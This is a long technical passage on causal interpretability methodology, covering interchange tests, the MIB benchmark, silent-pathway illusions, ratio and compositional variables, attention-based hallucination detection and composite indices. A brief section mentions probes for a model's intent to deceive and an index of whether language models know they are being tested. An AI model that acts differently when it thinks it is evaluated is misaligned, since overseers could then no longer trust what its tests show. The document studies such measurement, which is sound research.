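The score s in the addition network passes every interchange test, yet setting it does not have a determinate effect. Starting from the base activation (0.6, 4.2), we can raise s from 3 to 9 in several ways:

| Change | New activation | Score s | Output |
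|---|---|---|---|
| interchange with the source | (5.4, 7.8) | 9 | 12 |
| h₁ alone | (8.1, 4.2) | 9 | 7.5 |
| h₂ alone | (0.6, 14.2) | 9 | 20 |

The two results can both be right because the small model contains a second variable. Changing h₁ alone also lowers the network's record of x₃ from 3 to −1.5, and changing h₂ alone raises it to 11. In the small model, each of these edits sets two variables at once, and the model correctly predicts the outputs, 7.5 and 20. Causal abstraction therefore requires the output to depend on the activation only through s and the small model's other variables, not through s alone. This answers Spirtes's point that "changing one variable alone" has no meaning until someone says what the other variables are. It also means that the causal claim is about the small model as a whole and can't be made about the score by itself.

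When a variable occupies several dimensions, an interchange test does try more than one realisation of the same value. Suppose a second network stores x₁, x₂ and x₃ as h₁, h₂ and h₃ and adds them at the end. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (2, 7, 1) both have S = 9, but the first supplies (4, 5) for h₁ and h₂, while the second supplies (2, 7). With the same base as before, both exchanges give 12. The test therefore checks whether S has a determinate effect, since the two realisations could have led to different outputs.

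The check covers only values that some input produces. If x₁ and x₂ were equal in every prompt, a network that outputs 2h₁ + h₃ would pass all the same exchanges, because no source would supply (4, 5). The check also excludes edits that move the activation further than any natural input does, such as strong steering. High interchange accuracy is therefore evidence about exchanging natural values at that location, and much weaker evidence for a claim about adding a large multiple of a vector.

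A perfect score does not identify a unique algorithm either. In the second network, exchanging h₁ and h₂ confirms the hypothesis that the network starts by computing x₁ + x₂. Exchanging h₂ and h₃ gives 13, which confirms the hypothesis that it starts by computing x₂ + x₃. Both small models are causal abstractions of the network, although it never computes either partial sum. Real networks have the same problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not enough to show that the network implements it, and cites a proof that algorithms and the parts of a network can match in many ways.

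Sun and Toneva try to compare two networks without naming an algorithm for either. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then test whether the variants' activations can be used to tell which network they came from. If not, they count the two networks as sharing an interpretation. They validated this on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and produced 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measure averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Such a comparison could be combined with interchange tests, but it relies on similar activations as a sign of a shared algorithm, and it does not show what any variable means.

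### Results from the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, made interchange accuracy a standard test of methods for locating variables in language models. Its causal variable track has five tasks, each with a small causal model that the benchmark's designers wrote:

- In simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, the small model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter.
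- The easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, uses the same two variables.
- In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the units column carries a one.
- RAVEL asks about a city's country, continent or language, with a separate variable for each.
- In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name.

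For addition, the base might be 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. The base carries a one and the source doesn't, so successfully exchanging the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. In RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under test and half about another, so exchanging "continent" should change the answers about continent and leave the others unchanged. The designers excluded examples that the language model got wrong without intervention, so the results concern how models reach correct answers.

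The benchmark compared DAS with methods that learn which of a fixed set of numbers to exchange. These numbers were the activation's own entries, its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline exchanged the whole activation. The table gives interchange accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Selected entries | Selected autoencoder features | Whole activation |
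|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer position (colour questions) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| answer letter (colour questions) | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that fits its directions to the small model. The autoencoder features were generally no better than the activation's own entries. This casts some doubt on the assumption, made in many studies, that such features are the natural units of a network, although the comparison covers only variables that the designers chose in advance.

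The whole-activation column shows why accuracy is informative only when the test inputs are demanding. At the best layer, copying the whole activation from the source transferred the answer letter every time. Late in the network, the activation already contains the answer, so this result gives very little evidence about how the model finds it. The same method averaged only 53% for "continent" because it also changed answers that should have stayed the same.

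The carried one gave the weakest results. *MIB* reports accuracy at chance for Gemma-2 2B, with DAS averaging 31%, and only faint signs of success for Llama-3.1. The models may not carry a one at all, or they may represent it in a way that linear subspaces can't isolate. The results may differ between the models because Llama-3.1 processes a multi-digit number as a single token, whereas Gemma-2 processes each digit separately.

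For IOI, the causal model predicts the difference between the language model's scores for the two names instead of the name itself, and the benchmark measures squared error. DAS had modestly lower error than exchanging whole attention-head outputs: 2.20 versus 2.45 for the position of the repeated name, and 2.08 versus 2.82 for its identity.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition later based on the benchmark. Only one team entered the causal variable track, with two non-linear extensions of DAS. On Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. The more elaborate extension did about equally well. For the carried one, the simpler extension scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS, so the added flexibility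 didn't help where the linear method was weakest.

### A subspace that works through a silent pathway

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that an exchange can succeed for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output, with hidden layer (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so x reaches the output only through h₃.

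Suppose we now exchange the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. This changes the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 but keeps the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1, so the activation goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the small model predicts. The same calculation works for any pair of inputs, so interchange accuracy is 100%. But h₃, the only number that normally carries x to the output, still has its old value. The exchange took the source's value of x from h₁, which does not affect the output, and changed the output through h₂, which is 0 on every natural input.

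The mechanism is close to Grant and colleagues' hidden pathway, but here the researcher may have found the direction by optimising for the expected output, and that optimisation will use a silent pathway if one is available. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in language models, on indirect object identification (IOI) and factual recall. They split a learned direction in one MLP block into a part that the block's output weights map to zero and the remaining part. Most of the direction's effect depended on keeping the part mapped to zero. They didn't reject exchanging subspaces as a method, and they gave a successful case at a location that earlier work on the model had already identified.

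Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it can reject good ones. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The addition network supports part of this reply. Its direction for x₁ + x₂ also has a part that the output ignores, but that part helps to separate x₁ + x₂ from x₃. If we drop it and exchange only the rest, the output is 16 instead of the correct 12. An ignored part is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a direction.

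Even so, the copying network shows that a mistaken account of how a network works can have perfect interchange accuracy, and the reply doesn't rule this out. The addition network's edited activation, (5.4, 7.8), is the one it has on the input (4, 5, 3), whereas no input to the copying network produces its edited activation, (3, 2, 1). A researcher can look for this difference in a real model, though a correct exchange may also combine values that no prompt combines. It remains unclear how often DAS finds silent pathways in practice. A silent pathway may be good enough for someone who only wants to control the output, but it's a poor basis for explaining ordinary behaviour.

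### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that without this requirement the definition excludes almost nothing. Under their assumptions, *any* network can be mapped to *any* algorithm that solves the same task.

The main assumptions are that, at every layer, different inputs give different activations and each possible output has some activation that leads to it. The set of inputs must also be countable, as it is for text, and the algorithm's steps must fit into the order of the network's layers. Without interventions, the network must give the same answers as the algorithm.

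These assumptions are enough because the map itself can do the computation. Suppose an activation stores the input (1, 2, 3) as the single number 1.23. A sufficiently flexible map can read off the digits and calculate x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ or x₁ × x₂, whether or not the network computes any of them. After an exchange, the map has to run in reverse and supply an activation that leads to the new answer. By assumption at least one exists, and an unrestricted map can select it. The rival hypothesis for the addition network failed because two inputs shared an activation. Two inputs are unlikely to share exactly the same activation in a large language model, so hypotheses can rarely be refuted this way.

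Sutter and colleagues also tested the result on language models with random weights. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on IOI. An untrained model can't contain an algorithm for finding the indirect object, so the map must have supplied it. This demonstration is stronger than the proof in one respect, because these models didn't solve the task.

They call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Requiring linear maps makes the test informative, but only if models represent the relevant variables linearly. Allowing more complex maps removes that assumption but leaves no principled limit on their complexity. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build linearity into the theory, and point to small recurrent networks that store sequences in non-linear "onion" representations. They think experiments can settle the right way to divide up a network,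 but the experiment with random weights suggests that interchange accuracy alone isn't enough to do so.

Arad and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the competition. They warn that an expressive method may find variables that the language model doesn't have, and ask for more controls. The simpler extension did as well as the more elaborate one, which is some evidence that the gains didn't come from flexibility alone. A direct check would be to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If accuracy is as high there, the result is not evidence about what training produced.

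### When no experiment can count against the model

So far we have assumed that an exchange sets the small model's variable. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) ask how we could know whether it does. They distinguish an *action*, which a person performs in the world, from an *intervention*, which is an operation inside a causal model. An *interpretation* specifies which actions count as which interventions, and some natural interpretations make a model impossible to refute.

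They illustrate the problem with a conversation. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, the distribution of A won't change. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, she says her model has passed. But she would have rejected any action with a different result, so her model could not have failed. Someone who believed B causes A could accept the same data by classifying Omar's actions differently.

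Formally, the circular interpretation counts an action as an intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention. Every causal model that fits the ordinary data is then correct about all its interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements force this interpretation on any action that changes the data:

- An action that has exactly the effects the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
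- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph rules out doesn't count as any intervention.

To get a testable causal model, we therefore have to drop at least one of them. One option is to drop the first and allow only *perfect* interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to total cholesterol. In their invented numbers, LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average heart-disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Without interventions, the heart-disease score is on average 0.5 higher for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A model with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease then predicts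 that an intervention raising average total cholesterol by 1 will raise the average heart-disease score by 0.5.

An action that raises average LDL by 1 produces the right total but raises heart disease by 2. If the action counts as an intervention on the total, the model is wrong. The total and heart disease are enough to show this, even without knowing about LDL and HDL. Under the circular interpretation, a defender of the model could say that the action also affected heart disease directly, so it wasn't an intervention on the total alone.

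Another alternative drops the second requirement. An action that changes two variables then also counts as an intervention on each of them separately, and the model has to predict the action's result in each case. Both alternatives can be too strict, because one messy action among those available may rule out a model that is useful for all the others.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore consider counting only the simplest action that achieves the intended change. In their example, a person chooses among three positions on the left and three on the right. Of the three on the left, the middle one brings a reward of −1 and the other two bring +1, so a model with only "left" and "right" predicts that going left brings +1 two-thirds of the time. If the simplest way of going left is to pick one of its positions at random, the model is correct. If the simplest way is to walk the shortest distance,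 the person always ends up in the middle position and gets −1, so the model is wrong.

Researchers who edit activations face the same choice. They can reach a target score in the shortest way, by moving along the probe direction, or in the least specific way, by drawing at random from natural activations with that score. Calling either "the" intervention on the score is an interpretive decision that has to come before the result. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example where even that decision may be hard. Someone could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles, and there is no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

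DAS comes close to Sofia's position during training, because it searches for whichever exchange gives the predicted output and then counts that exchange as setting the variable. The test isn't circular, because the researcher fixes the learned directions and tries them on new inputs, and because a rotation can't fit everything. For the carried one in Gemma-2, for example, the search could choose any linear subspace at the layers and tokens that *MIB* examined, and its best result was still only 35%.

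## Ratios, shares and normalised scores

When one component of a weighted sum rises by 1, the sum always changes by that component's weight. A ratio is harder to interpret because it can rise when its numerator goes up or when its denominator goes down. Suppose a researcher divides one score, a, by another, b, and a later layer adds a and b. With a = 2 and b = 1, the ratio is 2 and the layer's output is 3. Raising a to 4 doubles the ratio and raises the output to 5. Lowering b to 0.5 instead also doubles the ratio, but lowers the output to 2.5.

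*Ratios in regression analyses with causal questions* (Mooldijk, Labrecque and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a ratio misled medical researchers. The researchers divided the width of the retina's small arteries by the width of its small veins to measure narrowing of the arteries, and found that this ratio was associated with cardiovascular problems. Later work traced these associations partly to wider veins.

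A regression that includes a ratio, but not its numerator and denominator separately, assumes that neither has any effect except through the ratio. Mooldijk and colleagues tested this assumption on BMI and blood pressure in 5,922 people from the Rotterdam Study. With BMI alone in the model, each extra kilogram was associated with a blood pressure 0.22 mm Hg higher in people 1.57 m tall and 0.16 mm Hg higher in people 1.82 m tall. The formula forces this order because it divides weight by height squared. When they entered weight, height and the product of the two separately, the order reversed, to 0.16 mm Hg in the shorter people and 0.23 in the taller. The estimate for the product was imprecise, so the data are better evidence against using BMI alone than for a larger effect in tall people.

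The same problem arises when the ratio is the outcome. If a new prompt changes a ratio of two scores, it may have changed either score or both. Mooldijk and colleagues suggest analysing the numerator and denominator separately.

### Dividing several scores by one length

In 1897 Karl Pearson showed that two ratios with the same denominator tend to correlate even if all three quantities are independent. Let v₁ and v₂ be the standard deviations of the numerators divided by their means, and v₃ the same for the denominator. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the approximate correlation:

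v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

If three uncorrelated quantities vary equally in proportion to their means, dividing two of them by the third gives ratios with a correlation of about 0.5. This happens, for example, when measurements of three bones are grouped in threes completely at random and two of the measurements in each group are divided by the third. Pearson called this "spurious correlation", and it is one form of the tautological association that Berrie and colleagues describe.

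Interpretability researchers can produce the same effect when they divide several scores from an activation by its length. Suppose eight activations cover every combination of h₁ = 4 or 6, h₂ = 4 or 6 and length = 20 or 30, with the remaining entries making up the rest of the length. The entries h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, but after division by the length their correlation is 0.49, because both ratios tend to be higher in the four shorter activations.

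In the earlier example, dividing by length removed a correlation because both scores grew in proportion to length. Here, neither score depends on length. A researcher can tell which case applies by checking, before dividing, whether the raw scores grow with length.

The averages of the scores matter too. If two scores are independent of each other and of the length L, and their averages are m₁ and m₂, the covariance of the two ratios is exactly

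m₁ × m₂ × (variance of 1/L)

This is zero if either score averages zero. Subtracting 5 from both h₁ and h₂ before dividing would therefore remove the correlation in the example. If one score averaged +5 and the other −5, the correlation would be −0.49. Probe scores with averages far from zero, perhaps because of a large constant b, are most susceptible to this effect.

The correlation also shrinks quickly when lengths vary less. If the length in the example had varied by only 2% of its mean, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.01. So the problem is likely to be worse in models whose activation lengths vary widely, such as Gemma.

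### When the network itself divides by the length

Dividing by length can also bring a score closer to what the network uses. In most current transformers, each attention or MLP block reads a normalised copy of the activation. Llama-2-7B divides the activation by the root mean square of its 4,096 entries, which equals the activation's length divided by 64, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor.

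Leaving out the learned factors and the constant 64, take the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8). Their lengths are 5 and 10. The projection on the first axis doubles from 3 to 6, but its ratio to the length is 0.6 in both cases. The normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8) both times, so the next block receives the same input and produces the same output. For a general probe direction w, the corresponding ratio is the cosine similarity,

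w·h / (‖w‖ ‖h‖)

If the next block uses only the first number of the normalised vector, the cosine, which is a ratio, is a better causal variable than the raw projection. Setting the raw projection to 3 has an ambiguous effect on the block, because (3, 4) gives it 0.6 and (3, 0) gives it 1. Setting the cosine to 0.6 always gives it 0.6, whether the vector is (3, 4), (6, 8) or (3, −4).

It also doesn't matter here which part of the ratio changed. Starting from (3, 4), a researcher could raise the cosine to 0.8 by increasing the first number to get (5.33, 4) or by reducing the second to get (3, 2.25). Both normalise to (0.8, 0.6), so anything that depends only on the normalised vector responds the same way to both edits.

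In a real model, the cosine has to match the model's calculation more closely. If a neuron has weights c and the normalisation's learned factors are g, the relevant direction has entries c₁g₁, c₂g₂ and so on, and a cosine with c would be slightly wrong. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the activation's entries before dividing, so the researcher has to subtract it before computing the length. The cosine also fixes the normalised activation along only one direction. The activations (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same cosine with the first axis, but a neuron that reads the second normalised entry receives 0.8 from one and −0.8 from the other.

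A further limit is that two activations can give one block the same input but the next block different inputs. This happens because each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the unnormalised original. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both normalise to (0.6, 0.8). If the block responds to that input by adding (1, −1), the activations become (4, 3) and (7, 7), whose cosines with the first axis are 0.8 and about 0.71.

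Doubling an activation changes its later direction in the same way as halving what the block adds to it. Rescaling therefore leaves the final output unchanged only after the last block, where only a final normalisation remains before the readout. This fits the earlier finding that an activation's length affects the output, though much less than its direction does. A cosine may therefore have a definite effect on the next block's output but a slightly ambiguous one on the model's answer.

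The activation's length also affects steering. Adding (1, 0) to (3, 4) raises the cosine from 0.6 to 0.71, but adding it to (6, 8) raises it only to 0.66. If the next block depends on the cosine, a fixed steering vector has less effect on prompts with longer activations. Scaling the steering vector in proportion to the activation's length would equalise the change.

### Parts of a whole

Some ratios are shares, where the denominator is the sum of the parts. Statisticians call such parts *compositional data*. *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data* (Arnold, Berrie and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two effects that one part can have. The *total effect* is the effect of increasing the part while the other parts stay the same, so the whole grows. The *relative effect* is the effect of increasing the part while the others fall by the same amount in total, so the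 whole stays fixed.

Their first example is the effect of the working population on an area's gross domestic product. A government considering more economic immigration wants the total effect, because the new workers would add to the population. A government considering job training wants the relative effect, because training makes economically inactive people active.

When the total is fixed, only the relative effect exists. A day has 24 hours, so someone who spends an hour more sitting must spend an hour less on something else. If sitting and physical activity are the only two categories, Arnold and colleagues consider it pointless to ask whether the benefit comes from sitting less or moving more, since these are the same change. With three or more categories, the relative effect depends on which of the others change to compensate.

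Tomova, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research*, simulated diets to see which effect the usual regressions recover. In the preprint, the outcome is body weight (the published version uses blood glucose). Each extra 100 kcal of sugar adds 5 kg if the rest of the diet stays the same, but only 2 kg if the sugar replaces other food. The other food must therefore add 3 kg per 100 kcal on average. These values are illustrative and are not estimates of effects in real diets.

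With these numbers, we can work out what happens when sugar's share of the diet rises from 10% to 12% for someone who eats 2,000 kcal, including 200 kcal of sugar:

| How the share rises | Change in diet | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| more sugar | +45 kcal of sugar | +2.3 kg |
| sugar replaces other food | +40 kcal of sugar, −40 kcal of other food | +0.8 kg |
| less of everything else | −333 kcal of other food | −10 kg |

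Sugar's share of a person's calories can rise by two percentage points whether the person gains or loses weight. Setting the share is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, even though each calorie has a fixed, additive effect on weight.

In the simulation, the relative effect of 2 kg per 100 kcal is equivalent to 0.4 kg for each percentage point of sugar. A regression of weight on sugar's share gave 0.14, although the data contained no confounding. Adding total calories to the regression raised the estimate to 0.35. When Tomova and colleagues added a common cause of all seven nutrients, the regression without total calories gave 0.47, which is closer to the true 0.4 than the 0.14 it gave without confounding. The confounding had partly cancelled the regression's original error, so an estimate near the right value did not show that the model was sound.

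Tomova and colleagues recommend a regression with a separate term for every part of the diet. In the simulation, this recovered the total effect of 5.0 with and without confounding. Subtracting from it the average effect of the other nutrients, weighted by their shares of the remaining diet, gave the correct relative effect of 2.0. They call the error from replacing several parts with a summary "composite variable bias", and separate it from confounding because it occurs even in data without confounding.

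Adjusting for total calories can also introduce an unintended substitution. *Food substitutions revisited*, a commentary on this kind of simulation, points out that the researcher then estimates the effect of eating one food instead of a mixture of all the others, without having chosen the mixture.

### Attention weights as shares

An attention block consists of several *heads*. When a head processes a token, it gives that token and each earlier one an *attention weight*. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head computes a vector from each of these tokens, called its *value*, and outputs the average of the values, weighted by the attention weights.

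Suppose an attention head attends to three tokens with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the tokens have scalar values 1, 3 and −1. The output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.0. A researcher wants to know what happens if the weight on the first token doubles to 0.4.

| What happens to the other weights | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| the second loses 0.2 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| the third loses 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.4 |
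| both fall in proportion | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.0 |
| both stay the same | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 |

The output falls if the first token's added weight comes from the second token and rises if it comes from the third. If both lose weight in proportion, the output stays the same, because the first token's value of 1 equals the average of the other two. The effect of attention to the first token is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies which tokens lose attention.

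The last row breaks the rule that the weights sum to one. Unlike the number of hours in a day, this sum is not fixed, because a researcher can overwrite attention weights with any numbers. A total effect therefore exists in a network, and here it is an increase of 0.2. However, the head never produces weights that sum to 1.2 by itself, so this edit carries the same risk as other activations outside the natural range.

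The way the network computes attention weights is a reason to prefer the proportional change. A head first computes a raw score for each token, then applies the *softmax* function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raising one token's raw score therefore lowers all the other weights by the same proportion. In the example, adding 0.98 to the first token's raw score produces the weights in the third row. Preferring the proportional change is still a choice, because a different prompt could change several raw scores together.

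The choice also matters for experiments that remove attention to a token. Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.8. Blocking the token before the softmax gives the weights (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the output stays at 1.0. The first edit measures the loss of the token's contribution, and the second measures the effect of replacing the token with the remaining ones. Two groups could easily disagree about whether a head depends on a token because they used different edits.

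The fixed sum also produces negative correlations. Each weight's covariances with all the others must add up to minus its own variance, so three weights that vary equally and are equally correlated have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. The division in the softmax guarantees this, but a researcher might mistake it for evidence that one token suppresses attention to another. Among 101 such weights the correlation would be only −0.01, so the effect matters mostly when a few tokens receive nearly all the attention.

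### The lookback ratio

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a detector from a ratio of attention weights to catch cases where a language model has the right facts in its prompt but writes something the prompt doesn't support. They hypothesised that such errors depend on how much the model attends to the prompt compared with its own earlier output.

For each head and each new token, they average the attention weights on the prompt's tokens (A_prompt) and the weights on the tokens the model has already written (A_new). The *lookback ratio* is

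A_prompt / (A_prompt + A_new)

Because the ratio uses averages, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.5 regardless of how long the prompt and the answer are. But the ratio can also change while the head's division of attention stays the same. Suppose a head always gives 80% of its attention to a prompt of 100 tokens. After 10 tokens of output, the average attention per token is 0.8% for the prompt and 2% for the output, and the ratio is 0.29. After 50 tokens, the averages are 0.8% and 0.4%, and the ratio is 0.67. The lengths of the prompt and the answer are components of this score, along with the attention weights. If unsupported statements tend to come early or late in an answer, a detector that uses the ratio could pick up their position.

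Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages and agreed with human judgments in 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained errors. The researchers then averaged the ratios of all 1,024 heads over each passage and fitted a linear classifier.

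The scores below show how often a classifier ranks a supported passage above an unsupported one, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier trained on ratios scored 85.3% when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 82.0% in the other direction. A classifier trained on the activations of layer 28 scored 83.6% and 84.7%, so neither was clearly better. When the classifiers had to judge windows of eight tokens instead of marked passages, the ratio classifier transferred better between tasks, scoring about 66% against 58% for the activation classifier. Within a single task, the activation classifier did better on these windows, scoring 97.3% on questions against 87.1% for the ratio classifier.

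Some heads had negative weights in the classifier, so a higher ratio on those heads counted against the text being supported. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself, which requires attending to earlier output. The weights alone are poor evidence for this, because Haufe and colleagues showed that a negative weight may only cancel noise. Comparing each head's average ratio on supported and unsupported passages would help.

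Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to improve the model's output. The model generated eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and they kept the one that the detector scored as best supported. This raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6% on a second set of 1,000 news articles, and accuracy on questions from 71.2% to 74.2%.

This method only selects among texts the model has already written, so it does not intervene on the ratio. The chosen text has different words as well as different attention, and its better ratio may be a by-product of better content. In the same experiment, Chuang and colleagues also used a text classifier to choose among candidates by predicting whether the source supports them, without measuring attention. It reached 59.0% on summaries and 74.2% on questions, nearly the same as the lookback detector, though its developers had trained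 it on about 731,000 examples. Any sufficiently good predictor of errors can improve the output this way, whether or not what it measures causes them.

Chuang and colleagues did not set the ratio itself in any of their experiments, though they mention changing the attention weights directly as possible future work. *LEMON* (2026), which concerns monitoring new language models through their attention maps, describes the ratio as a predictor of unsupported text. It also covers the first token of an answer, which the original formula leaves open. That token has no earlier output to attend to, so *LEMON* sets the average attention on earlier output to zero, and the ratio is then 1 however the head's attention changes.

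To test whether the ratio is a cause, a researcher could raise the attention on the prompt while the model writes, and count the unsupported statements. The researcher would have to specify which heads to change, which prompt tokens gain attention and which output tokens lose it, and would also need to compare several edits that reach the same ratio. Shifting a head's attention to the sentence containing the answer can produce the same lookback ratio as shifting it to an irrelevant sentence, but only the first edit would probably make the answer more accurate.

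## Composite indices

A composite index is ambiguous in the same way as a ratio. It also depends on someone's choice of parts and weights, and that choice is usually based on a theory of what the parts have in common.

### Two readings of an index

On the *reflective* reading, one hidden quantity causes all the items in an index, and combining them is a way to estimate it. Psychologists usually think of reading comprehension this way, as something that causes performance on verbal tests. If η is the hidden quantity and Xᵢ an item, then

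Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where the loading λᵢ gives the strength of the link and εᵢ is noise. On the *formative* reading, the items together make up the quantity. Population change is births minus deaths plus net migration, and no hidden "population change" causes the births.

*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a paper in the philosophy of measurement, separates sums like this one, whose parts share a unit, from indices like socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and occupational prestige. Births and deaths are both counts of people, so they need no weighting, but there is no obvious way to decide how many dollars of income should count as much as a year of education. Researchers often standardise the parts and weight them equally, but this choice is a convention.

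Probe scores have no common unit, since doubling a probe's weights doubles its score without changing what it detects. Standardising the scores gives them a common unit, but that unit depends on the data used. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) defines an "Evaluation Awareness Index" as the mean of three standardised differences in a model's outputs. Because the index is standardised over all the experimental conditions, adding one condition can change the index for the others. The paper also reports the raw measures, so readers can tell when this happens.

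An index that combines three probes that all try to detect an intention to deceive is probably reflective, whereas an average of deception, refusal and evaluation-awareness scores labelled "risk" is formative.

### Why a good fit is not evidence of a cause

Researchers often use factor analysis to check whether one hidden factor can account for the correlations among a set of items. If it can, they average the items and treat the average as a measure of a cause. VanderWeele objects that the fit depends only on the correlations among the items. Those correlations would be the same whether only the hidden factor affected the outcome or only the items did. He calls a reflective model *structural* if the items have no effects of their own and everything that affects them does so through the factor.

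Probe scores can fit one factor for an uninteresting reason: if activations differ mostly in length, the hidden factor may be just the length.

The structural claim has consequences that data can contradict. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, prove that if it holds, the average difference in an item between any two groups must be proportional to the item's loading:

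(difference in Xᵢ) / λᵢ = (difference in Xⱼ) / λⱼ

Suppose three scores have loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and we compare prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers. Differences of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.30 are consistent with a single factor because they are proportional to the loadings, but differences of 0.45, 0.30 and 0 are inconsistent with one, however well the factor explains the correlations among the scores. This test works even if the comparison is confounded, because under the structural model a confounder could also affect the scores only through the factor.

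VanderWeele and Vansteelandt turn this into two statistical tests. The first estimates the loadings and assumes that the items' noise is independent. The second doesn't require estimating the loadings but needs at least three groups. The second seems safer for probe scores, since scores computed from the same activation are likely to share noise.

They applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. In a study of 12,998 people, those in the top third of the scale were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as those in the bottom third. When the statements were taken separately, the risk ratio was between 0.72 and 0.85 for four of them, but 0.98 for the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". The structural model predicts a statistic of about 4 for the first test and about 8 for the second,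 but the results were 57.25 and 141.73. The data therefore rule out a single hidden satisfaction variable as the only link between the items and mortality, but they do not establish which alternative is right. Passing such tests with many outcomes and treatments would support the structural model without proving it.

### The social integration index

VanderWeele's main example is an analysis of 76,362 women in the Nurses' Health Study. The researchers scored each woman from 0 to 3 on attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status, and added the four scores. They measured these four factors in 1992 and recorded new cases of coronary heart disease until 2014.

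Women in the top quarter of the index developed heart disease at about 79% of the rate of women in the bottom quarter (hazard ratio 0.79). When the researchers analysed the items separately, attending religious services more than once a week had a hazard ratio of 0.82, and the other three items had ratios close to 1. Analysing all the items together gave similar results.

The item results do not support helping people make friends or join clubs as a way to prevent heart disease, though the first result might suggest it. The item results may still reflect confounding, because women who often attend services could differ from other women in ways the researchers did not measure. Other outcomes could depend on other items. In a separate study of deaths from all causes, marriage also had a weak protective association.

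Splitting an index into its items doesn't guarantee that each item is a well-defined cause. VanderWeele points out that religious services differ in length, content and demands on attendees, and that marriages differ in quality. An item's effect can be as ambiguous as the whole index's, and the same applies to a probe score inside a "risk index".

### An index of three scores

Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be uncorrelated scores, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the behaviour y depends only on the first:

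I = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3
y = 0.6z₁

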